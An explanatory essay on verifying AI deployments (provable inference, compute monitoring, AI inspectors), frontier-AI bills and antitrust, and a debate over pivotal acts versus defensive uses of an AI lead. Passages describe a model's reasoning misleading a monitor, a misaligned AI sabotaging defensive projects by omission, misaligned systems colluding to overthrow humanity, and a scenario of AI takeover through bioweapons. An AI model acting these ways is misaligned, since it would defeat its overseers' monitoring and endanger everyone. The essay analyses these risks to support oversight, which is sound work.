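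FlashProve still uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as answering the request. That is too much for Magma to prove every reply, but IAIA needs only a sample. Suppose Magma secretly used an untested model for 1% of its replies. If IAIA chose 300 replies at random, it would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that Magma could not prove. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, so proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 47 minutes.

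The sample has to include replies that Magma would prefer to hide. IAIA could collect replies from customers, or make Magma finalize its record of replies before learning which ones IAIA will choose. Even then, 300 checks would almost certainly miss a model that Magma used for one reply in a million.

The prototype is also limited to 1,024 tokens per request, while an agent that works for hours may use millions. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team won't promise that its paper, its formal mathematical version and the running code all match. Anthropic has published the code, so competitors and governments can look for mistakes themselves. They would have little reason to trust a secret verification tool from the company they want to verify.

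### Accounting for the other chips

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced a reply, but not which chip produced it or what Magma's other chips were doing. Suppose Magma has agreed to use 10,000 chips only for serving customers. If IAIA calculates from Magma's records that the replies would have needed only 8,000, Magma may be using the other 2,000 to train a new model. Requiring proofs for randomly chosen replies would stop Magma from accounting for those 2,000 chips with replies that the approved model never wrote, but IAIA would still need evidence from the data centre itself.

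IFP describes several ways to monitor how a data centre uses its AI chips. Meters could record how much power the chips draw, which may show whether they are training a model or running one. Secure features in the chips could report how their owner uses them. An automatic system could repeat a small part of the data centre's work and compare the results, without showing the inspector any sensitive data.

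None of these methods is mature, so IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, or AIVEC, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry. It would decide what needs to be verified under future agreements and by when, pay for research, and give researchers access to the hardware they need for testing. A rack-scale AI system can cost more than $3 million, so Magma could help considerably by lending equipment. AIVEC would also coordinate construction of a data centre whose owner could prove how every part of it was used.

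IFP also wants a contest in which teams receive small clusters of chips and sign mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest is a good way to test the tools, because a real agreement would give each side a strong reason to cheat. The contest would also reveal weaknesses that AI companies on the consortium might prefer to leave alone.

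Meters and proofs only help with data centres that IAIA knows about, so IFP would have intelligence agencies search for large undeclared sites using satellite and infrared images, chip sales records and human sources. These agencies already track nuclear material in a similar way to support the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Any system that covers both the United States and China has to satisfy experts from both countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how the two countries could jointly develop tools that both would trust. The group, which includes Chinese and Western researchers, expects oversight, mathematical proofs and technical infrastructure to complement one another, but warns that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

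### Developers' AI systems as inspectors

Some promises are about what a company's staff and agents do, which a power meter cannot measure. Karnofsky suggested that AI projects could let one another's AI systems look for signs of danger and report only the relevant facts. IFP describes a similar AI inspector, which would examine confidential records, give the shortest sufficient answer and then have its memory wiped.

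Suppose Magma and a rival agree that people must review at least a tenth of the experiments their AI systems design. They write down the exact questions and choose an inspector model that both have examined. The rival runs the inspector on a sealed computer in its own building and gives it the month's research records. The inspector can answer each question only with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". If there are 20 questions, the answers carry at most 32 bits of information, about as much as four typed letters, so even a dishonest inspector could not leak much of the rival's research through them.

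But the rival also controls what the inspector sees. It could leave forbidden experiments out of the records, so the companies would need to compare the records with the data centre's power use and computing time. It could also plant misleading text in the records, much as Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. It could practise on a copy of the inspector first.

False accusations could also destroy the agreement. If five companies are each checked every month and each check wrongly reports a breach 1% of the time, there is a 45% chance of at least one false report in a year. The companies should therefore agree that human inspectors from a neutral body will confidentially review any reported breach before anyone makes a public accusation or stops complying.

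As with Magma's monitoring of its own agents, at least some of the checks should not depend on AI judgement, in case the AI inspector is misaligned.

### Rules in the United States and China

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that in September 2026 senators expected none of that month's AI proposals to advance. By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, though none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

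| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or public use |

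The SAFE AI Act comes closest to granting the powers Karnofsky imagined for IAIA. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI improves and require human oversight of the company's AI research, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI development. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It was the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

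The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately under the SAFE AI Act, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to come into force. A developer with a seven-month lead would lose it long before then, so Magma could not count on those measures to protect anyone during its lead.

The government already blocks some models without such a law. ARI reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases based on criteria it had not specified. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a way to formalise this practice. Publishing the criteria would be an improvement, because developers can't prepare to meet requirements they don't know. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

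China is moving towards legislation too. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in November that the country's economic planning agency had promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. China's rules could help Magma even if they differ from American ones, as long as the two governments can verify the parts they have in common.

Rivalry between the United States and China may keep countries from trying to establish shared standards and monitoring. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* that the United States had drafted a letter warning 35 countries that had joined US-led AI initiatives that they could not also join China's AI framework. An agency like IAIA would need members from both groups, or at least rules that let the groups accept each other's inspections.

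### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that limit what customers can buy. Karnofsky warned in 2022 that companies would therefore have to carefully design any deals to avoid a race.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim may be hard to prove, because leaders can support the same policy without having made an agreement. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make company lawyers more cautious about safety meetings with competitors.

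Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views on such a waiver in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust guidance would probably be enough to let companies share test methods and reports of dangerous incidents, because sharing these doesn't limit what customers can buy. An agreement to delay new models does, so it would need firmer legal protection. A government limit like the one in the SAFE AI Act would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be following the law and wouldn't need to make a deal with their competitors.

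### Whether leaders write rules for themselves

A company that helps to write the rules can entrench its lead by making them expensive to follow. If an audit cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. A company can also protect itself from the government by proposing weak rules that replace stronger ones.

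The leading developers have all taken part in the drafting. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its proposal for federal rules in the same week in June that Altman met congressional leaders. In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

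Anthropic provides the strongest evidence for the charge. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects to several parts of it:

- Outside evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
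- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of releasing it.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

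Hashim also thought the draft had good provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved, because the administration was blocking models on criteria it had not specified. But that doesn't explain why the court should hear about only one kind of harm. The draft is a serious problem for the argument that a cautious company should stay in the lead so it can push for good rules, because Anthropic used its influence to propose weaker rules than those in the bill already before Congress.

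Governments still need what the leading developers know. A government can use Magma's test methods and technical advice without letting Magma decide what level of risk is acceptable. ARI and other organisations asked for this division of roles in a September letter to Senate leaders, which calls for binding standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now support independent audits, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, which itself advocates such audits. How much the audits achieve will depend on who hires the auditors. If a regulator assigned auditors and paid them from a fee on all large developers, they would have less reason to please the companies they inspect. The regulator could protect small companies by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of ability.

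Magma could make its proposals more believable by showing how they would have constrained the company in the past. If a rule would have delayed one of Magma's past releases but none of its smaller competitors', people would have less reason to suspect that Magma wrote the rule for its own benefit.

### Monitoring to enforce a halt

Karnofsky sees monitoring as a way to help cautious developers keep building safely, but some researchers want it mainly so that everyone can stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of AI that far exceeds human ability.

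Their agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. The ban would rule out training a model like R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and trained with about four times as many operations as the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI.

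To enforce the limits, the member countries would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and watch how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit. But they would reach the lower limit in about a week, so an unmonitored group could still do some training that it should report under the agreement.

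Better training methods would weaken the limits over time, because developers could build more capable models with the same number of operations. The agreement therefore also bans some AI research. Research would be much harder to monitor than chips, since researchers can develop useful ideas without a data centre. Inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, and a government could misuse inspection powers against researchers it disliked.

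Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would give up useful AI and the United States' lead, and that it could help authoritarian governments. They still prefer a halt because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to make superhuman AI safe. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

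Their disagreement with Karnofsky depends largely on whether Magma could make powerful AI safe enough to use before losing its lead. If so, a halt would delay AI that could repair software and watch for dangerous systems. Otherwise, there would be no safe way to get those benefits, and each improvement in Magma's AI would add to the danger.

IFP prefers a middle course in which governments would slow only the most dangerous kinds of automated research, and only after AI passed a threshold agreed in advance. Chips could still serve customers and support safety work. But inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous research from permitted research inside the same data centre, and existing tools can't do this reliably. IFP expects that a trustworthy international agreement made now would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down.

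## How these uses differ from a pivotal act

An international halt works only if governments agree to it and enforce it. A developer with powerful enough AI might instead stop every rival without asking anyone, which is how people usually picture a pivotal act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* as a large task "that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world" (Yudkowsky, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

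Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processors, are the chips that developers use to train most advanced AI. He doesn't want anyone to do this. It would require tiny machines to find chips all over the world, and he thought it would be needlessly difficult to align an AI for that job. The example represents a level of power slightly above what an AI would need to stop everyone else from building a lethal system. He expected every real pivotal act to remain too shocking for public debate, so he chose one that he could honestly say he did not support.

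A pivotal act can involve many actors and no force, although most discussion assumes that one developer acts alone and by force. In its broadest technical sense, the term covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. A global institution that reliably kept everyone from building misaligned AI would qualify. So might using AI to copy 50 researchers' minds into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each of them more than 5,800 years to work on alignment during a seven-month lead. An action that only slightly improves humanity's chances, such as patching the software in one country's hospitals, does not count.

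### Why Yudkowsky considers defence too weak

His argument runs as follows:

1. Several developers will soon be able to build AI that could kill everyone, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. Yudkowsky guessed that five others would have this ability two years after the leader. If all the large developers held back, smaller ones would still get there later with less computing power.
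2. A developer can't remove this danger by building only weak AI. A sponge is perfectly safe, he remarked, but owning one does not stop a rival that is six months behind.
3. Somebody therefore has to stop the others while few developers have such AI.
4. That takes great power, because the others do not want to stop and are almost as capable as the leader. An AI is "passively safe" if it is too weak to do serious harm even when misaligned. Yudkowsky thinks that no passively safe AI could stop them, and that if the job were so easy, people could do it now without AI.
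5. The leader must therefore run an AI that could kill everyone and rely on having designed it not to. The AI can't learn the task by trial and error, because people would notice the first failed attempt to destroy the world's chips.

Neither hardening nor demonstrations meet this standard. Magma can repair a hospital's software, but a careless company can still train a misaligned AI the next day. A demonstration helps only if it persuades someone with enough power to stop every such project. Yudkowsky's example of an inadequate measure was having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter.

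Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes other parts of Yudkowsky's argument, shares some of this pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he expected no strong consensus about the danger until AI already posed a meaningful existential risk each year. He also saw a good chance that the world's response would be totally unproductive even if a consensus formed.

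The first two steps of Yudkowsky's argument have held up fairly well, since Z.ai matched much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability within months. The fourth is weaker, because Mythos Preview found flaws that people had missed for decades while it was still far from able to kill everyone. AI can therefore do new protective work before it becomes that dangerous. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that none of this work stopped Z.ai from training GLM-5.3. But he considers one act at a time, and many limited measures might together achieve what none could alone. They might also make it possible to survive a misaligned AI, in which case nobody would have to prevent every one.

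Limited measures take time to add up, so their success depends heavily on how suddenly AI transforms the world. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. According to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he has put the chance of this at 40%. In a faster transition, many defences would still be unfinished when the most dangerous systems arrived.

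### Critch's case against planning one

The AI researcher Andrew Critch published two posts on pivotal acts in 2022. In the first, he considers a company that plans to use its AI to shut down all rival projects. The company might hack their computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flood the media with campaigns against them, or threaten them.

Critch thought a company's plan for a pivotal act would start doing harm years before anyone carried it out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. These people would work badly with other institutions and, as the company grew, might come to distrust one another. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing staff and race harder, partly out of fear for their own safety. Once the company had the technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them.

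Critch also rejected the assumption that the company must do everything itself. He argued that before it could shut down its rivals, it would probably develop other surprising abilities. It could show these to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate AI. Critch was in effect proposing the demonstrative use of a lead as an alternative to force. He thought humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he did not want AI companies to be the ones planning this.

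One reply to Critch is that people consider pivotal acts because they have little hope of persuading governments. Four years later, members of Congress have drafted bills that would let the government block dangerous models, which supports Critch, but Congress has not passed any of them.

A plan for a pivotal act can increase the danger even if the act itself would reduce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals' AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pivotal act would cut this to 1% but add an independent 10% chance that the leader's own AI causes one, for a combined risk of 10.9%. The plan also frightens rivals into racing, which raises the risk from their AI to 25% unless the leader acts in time. If the leader has a 30% chance of doing so, the overall risk is 0.3 × 10.9% + 0.7 × 25%, or about 20.8%, slightly more than the 20% without the plan.

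Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), proposes an alternative called a pivotal process, which reaches an equally decisive outcome through the actions of many people and institutions. Critch accepted Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, but concluded that no single actor should try to change the world's course, because doing so would take such dangerous power. A process can change the world piece by piece, without any participant alarming everyone else by preparing to transform it alone. Critch argued that attempting such a process would be safer and more practical than attempting a pivotal act, but didn't predict that humanity would manage the necessary coordination.

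Hardening, detection, demonstrations and common standards could be part of such a process. Magma might supply the software repairs while governments inspect data centres and universities test models.

### The dispute over an AI immune system

Critch's example was an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, far more secure. It would also use a network of emitters to send out electromagnetic pulses and disable any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed different parts.

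Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

He also asked whether "way more secure" meant secure against attacks like Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by rapidly reading nearby cells. Another reader answered that Rowhammer works only if the attacker knows the exact hardware and software and can run code on the machine for long enough. Engineers can rule this out by building machines with code that can't be changed and very few connections, or by making three separate computers agree on each result.

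However, a detector of rogue AI probably can't be that simple. It has to analyse complicated data from untrusted machines, and its owners have to update it as AI changes. Another reader argued that this makes the detector hackable. A hostile AI would only need to keep it from triggering long enough to disable some emitters or move to computers the pulses couldn't reach.

False alarms are another problem. If the system checked 10,000 data centres every hour and made one false identification in 10 million checks, it would wrongly attack about nine data centres a year. Some might be in China or Russia, whose governments might treat the attack as an act of war, since an emitter might need an explosive charge and would then resemble a missile.

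These objections are strong against the emitters but much weaker against the plan to secure the internet, which countries could carry out without attacking anyone. They don't refute Critch's general point, because he had asked readers to suppose that the system would work. But Critch did not give an example of a process that would clearly be enough without coercion, and Yudkowsky did not answer the concern that planning a pivotal act makes rivals race. Neither settled whether a noncoercive process could finish in time. Slow cooperation might prevent the participants from causing a disaster but leave a reckless outsider free to cause one.

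### The two approaches compared

The table compares the defensive and demonstrative uses with a pivotal act by one developer.

| | Defensive and demonstrative uses | Pivotal act by one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Hospitals, companies and governments mostly choose whether to accept help, though monitoring can affect people who never agreed to it | Rivals and their governments do not agree |
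| Force | None for repairs or demonstrations, but some if detection leads to enforcement | Sabotage, destruction or threats |
| Capability needed | Existing AI can do some of the work, but defenders have to keep up with attackers | Enough to overcome every rival and any state that protects one |
| Trust needed | Varies by task, and people can check many results before using them | Very high, because the AI acts on a huge scale without a trial run |
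| Reversibility | Users can remove a bad patch, but nobody can take back published information | Companies could replace chips over several years, but a war or an escaped AI might do permanent damage |
| If the leader overestimates its AI's safety | Harm to the systems it serves, and possibly a global catastrophe if it is in wide use | Probably a global catastrophe |
| If the leader overestimates the danger from rivals | The repairs are still useful against ordinary criminals | The leader has attacked other companies for nothing |
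| If one rival escapes | The defences may limit the damage | The act has failed unless the leader can repeat it, and the rival has a reason to retaliate |

Karnofsky's deployment rule can make a pivotal act look better than the table suggests. In the earlier example, a defensive system that cut the risk from others from 20% to 15% was worth using only if its own risk was below 5.9%. If a pivotal act would cut the same risk from 20% to 1%, the limit on its own risk rises to 19.2%. If it would cut the risk from 95% to 5%, the limit is 94.7%.

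This helps explain why Yudkowsky, who considers catastrophe close to certain by default, would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who put the default risk at 20% should demand a much safer system. The rule also leaves out any war the act might start and whether the people who would bear the risk had accepted it.

### Drastic measures

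Defensive deployment comes closest to a pivotal act when Magma helps a government or international body try to stop people anywhere in the world from deploying dangerous AI. Karnofsky hoped that this partner would already have AI rules to enforce.

Suppose IAIA learns that a company is about to release a misaligned system and refuses to delay. Magma could first warn the company's customers and refuse to sell it anything. A court could then order the company to switch off its data centre. If the company operated in a country that ignored IAIA, another government might use Magma's AI to interrupt the training run with a cyberattack, and bomb the data centre if that failed. Stopping this one company would not be pivotal if five others were close behind, but it would become part of a pivotal act if governments stopped every dangerous project.

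Karnofsky reserved such "drastic measures" for a situation where nothing milder could stop dangerous deployments. IAIA would then recommend that governments suppress AI development by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military intervention. He noted that governments had suppressed dangerous technologies before, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons.

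These precedents are only partly reassuring. Countries phased out most chlorofluorocarbons through a treaty while industry supplied substitutes, and a few violators could not undo the benefit. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons have probably kept many countries from building them, but nine have them anyway. That kind of partial success would not be enough if one misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe.

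Karnofsky's deployment rule could lead Magma and IAIA to support releasing a system with a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned, but he wanted this to be a last resort.

These uses differ from a company's own pivotal act mainly because governments decide whether to use force. Voters and courts can hold some governments to account, and a government can refuse a company's request. But the difference shrinks if the government depends on Magma's AI to find the targets, assess the danger and design the attack. Magma, or a misaligned system inside it, could then largely determine the decision. The government should therefore get evidence from at least one source that Magma does not control.

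### Whether widespread defence can be enough

Governments would need such measures less if the world could withstand a dangerous AI that nobody had stopped. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that this may be possible.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, the United States and China race, and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the leading American company slows down in time to make its AI's reasoning understandable. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) treats only the first as realistic and objects that the second depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

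Buterin thinks the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if an AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to install sensors and air filters in buildings.

His estimates for airborne disease show how the effects of separate defences could multiply. Transmission might fall by a factor of 4 with better air, 3 with quick alerts to people who are infected, and 1.5 with stronger immune systems, which would make a combined factor of 18. In a population without immunity, someone with measles infects about 15 others. With all three defences, they would infect about 0.8 on average, so the outbreak would die out.

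But the defences would have to be almost everywhere. If they covered the places where 80% of transmission occurs, each infected person would still infect about 3.7 others. To bring that number below one, they would have to cover about 99% of transmission. For a disease that normally spreads to three people, 71% would be enough. Against the most contagious pathogens, Buterin's argument depends on how fast people could equip billions of homes and workplaces.

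Buterin does not claim that humans would easily win such a conflict. He thinks that if an attack was likely to fail at least partly, an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk it. Even this requires three things:

- Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security.
- The AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once.
- It must not control information so thoroughly that nobody tries to resist.

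He is optimistic about software security in the long run, because developers could use AI to find every important bug before release. People could resist manipulation by using AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interest, starting with politicians, officials and other important decision-makers. He sums up his preference as more "armor the sheep" and less "hunt down all the wolves".

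Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that protecting potential targets is better than pursuing attackers where it works, but doubted that it always works. Societies catch murderers, for example, because they can't give everyone body armour. He also thought that defences good enough to prevent a sudden total defeat might not win the war that followed. In the AI 2027 scenario, France could make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose to the robot armies that Consensus-1 controls in the United States and China.

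Defence can work against a single attacker if people can also find it and shut it down, despite the familiar objection that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose defences stop 99% of attacks. A hostile AI that can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If there is also a 50% chance after each failure that somebody identifies the attacker and stops it for good, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 2%. Defence works much less well against thousands of unknown users of an open-weight model, because stopping one does not stop the rest.

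The evidence from software is mixed. Project Glasswing has helped companies repair their own code, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened test network in every run. Buterin may still be right about the long run, but nobody yet knows how to reach that point before attacks become catastrophic.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo's strongest objection is that there may be no trustworthy AI to build these defences. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, and the leader uses its advantage to buy, absorb or ruin its competitors. The misaligned AI could then fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

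In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Tom Davidson suggested that a company could check for this sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the pressure could have a substantial effect if everyone in the company was committed to it. Magma could use the test for hospital software with little effort, but it would reveal little about attacks that no human had thought of.

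On the same page, Yudkowsky raised a more everyday doubt, which was that people who are able to build a defence may not build it in time. People had begun to report psychosis brought on by conversations with AI, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. Glasswing is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic put its best hacking model to defensive use before anything comparable was widely available.

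They also disagreed about how far behind a trustworthy defender could be without losing. Kokotajlo feared that a defender six months behind a misaligned leader would lose. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected that making AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that. Davidson replied that building robots and factories on a large scale would take years, so six months might not matter much.

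How these uses differ from a pivotal act depends partly on how AI progress accelerates. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same if every AI grows exponentially, but increases if growth speeds up as AI improves.

For example, let the leader start 20% ahead, with abilities of 1.2 and 1.0 on some scale. If both grow by 10% a month, the leader is always 20% ahead. But suppose that each AI's growth rate rises in proportion to its ability, starting at 12% a month for the leader and 10% for the follower. Each then follows

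A(t) = A₀ / (1 − 0.1 A₀t),

where A₀ is its starting ability and t is the time in months. After six months the leader is at 4.3 and the follower at 2.5. After eight months they are at 30 and 5, so the leader is six times as capable. Throughout this period the follower is only about seven weeks behind. No real AI could keep to this formula, which reaches infinity soon afterwards, but it shows why a short lag could be harmless in one world and fatal in another.

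Having several developers also helps only if at least one has trustworthy AI. Finnveden warned that several misaligned systems might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson thought people could offer one of the systems a better deal for exposing the others, and that human legal institutions would make the offer more believable. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which system was honest once all were far more intelligent than humans.

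### How rivals may respond

Rival states may act before they know whether the leader's intentions are defensive. A state that expects another to deploy transformative AI within two years can accept the deployment, seek an agreement beforehand, or try to prevent it by force.

States sometimes accept a rival's rise. Britain let the United States overtake it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons. But the political scientist Graham Allison found that 12 of the 16 challenges to a dominant power he studied ended in war. A worried state could start with sanctions, such as cutting off the leader's supply of chips. It could also try sabotage, as the United States and Israel did when they destroyed Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm. Sabotage would probably only delay a determined developer, and if it failed, the state might turn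 to a military strike.

A developer preparing a pivotal act gives its rivals the best reason to strike first. It also has to keep its plan secret, so it can't reassure them. A purely defensive programme may alarm them too, since an AI that finds flaws in a country's own power grid can find them in another country's. Also, if one side repaired all its networks first, it could attack with little fear of a cyberattack in return.

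Magma could reduce this fear by giving foreign hospitals and power companies the same repairs as domestic ones, at the same time. It could also let inspectors confirm that the system was not searching foreign networks for weaknesses to exploit. Magma would lose some secrecy and its country would lose some military advantage, and its own government might object.

An agreement before deployment would have to cover what the AI is for as well as whether it is safe. Countries might easily agree to let it look for new medicines or cleaner energy. They would find it much harder to agree on preventing global catastrophes, because that could involve watching their computers or interfering with their weapons. Rivals could distrust the protective work that Magma considers most important more than any other use, so it would be easier to start with repairs than with surveillance.

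The two sides could also make some uses physically impossible without both sides' approval. Nuclear weapons have locks that more than one person must release. Two governments might build similar locks into a data centre so that neither could start a very large computation without the other's permission. Negotiating and building such a system would probably take longer than a seven-month lead, so governments would need to begin before anyone had transformative AI.

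### Whether a defensive lead concentrates power

Magma could gain enormous power without attacking anyone. Karnofsky's containment strategy requires the cautious side's AI to remain at least as powerful as all the less safe systems combined. If Magma supplies most of that AI, Magma's own restraint becomes one of the few limits on what it can do.

Buterin considers such dominance dangerous because if the world builds up one supreme AI and it turns out to be misaligned, nobody else could resist it. He expects political pressure to tie the leading AI closely to the military, which would make the problem worse. He therefore wants advanced technology to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, and he is wary of well-meaning people joining a leading company to help it win faster. He still supports slowing the most dangerous work, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware, provided that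 armed forces cannot exempt themselves.

Kokotajlo agreed that building one dominant AI is not the only path and worried about giving a few executives and a president unaccountable power. He would prefer countries to govern AI together, through something like the UN Security Council. A reader pointed out that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so the United States or China could block any action against its own developers.

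Some defensive uses concentrate power more than others. If Magma repairs a hospital's software, the hospital keeps the repair even if Magma goes bankrupt or turns hostile. But if Magma monitors the hospital's network every day, it can see the hospital's data, raise the price of the service or withdraw it. A government that used Magma's AI for its police, power grid and army would be in a far worse position.

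Magma could limit this dependence by publishing finished repairs, letting customers run detection tools on their own computers, and helping them keep a second supplier. It could also commit in advance to a date for opening a restricted programme to all qualified defenders. None of these steps requires it to release its best model's weights. But a second supplier six months behind Magma might be good enough to repair hospital software and still, if Kokotajlo is right, be far too weak to resist Magma's AI if that AI proved to be misaligned.
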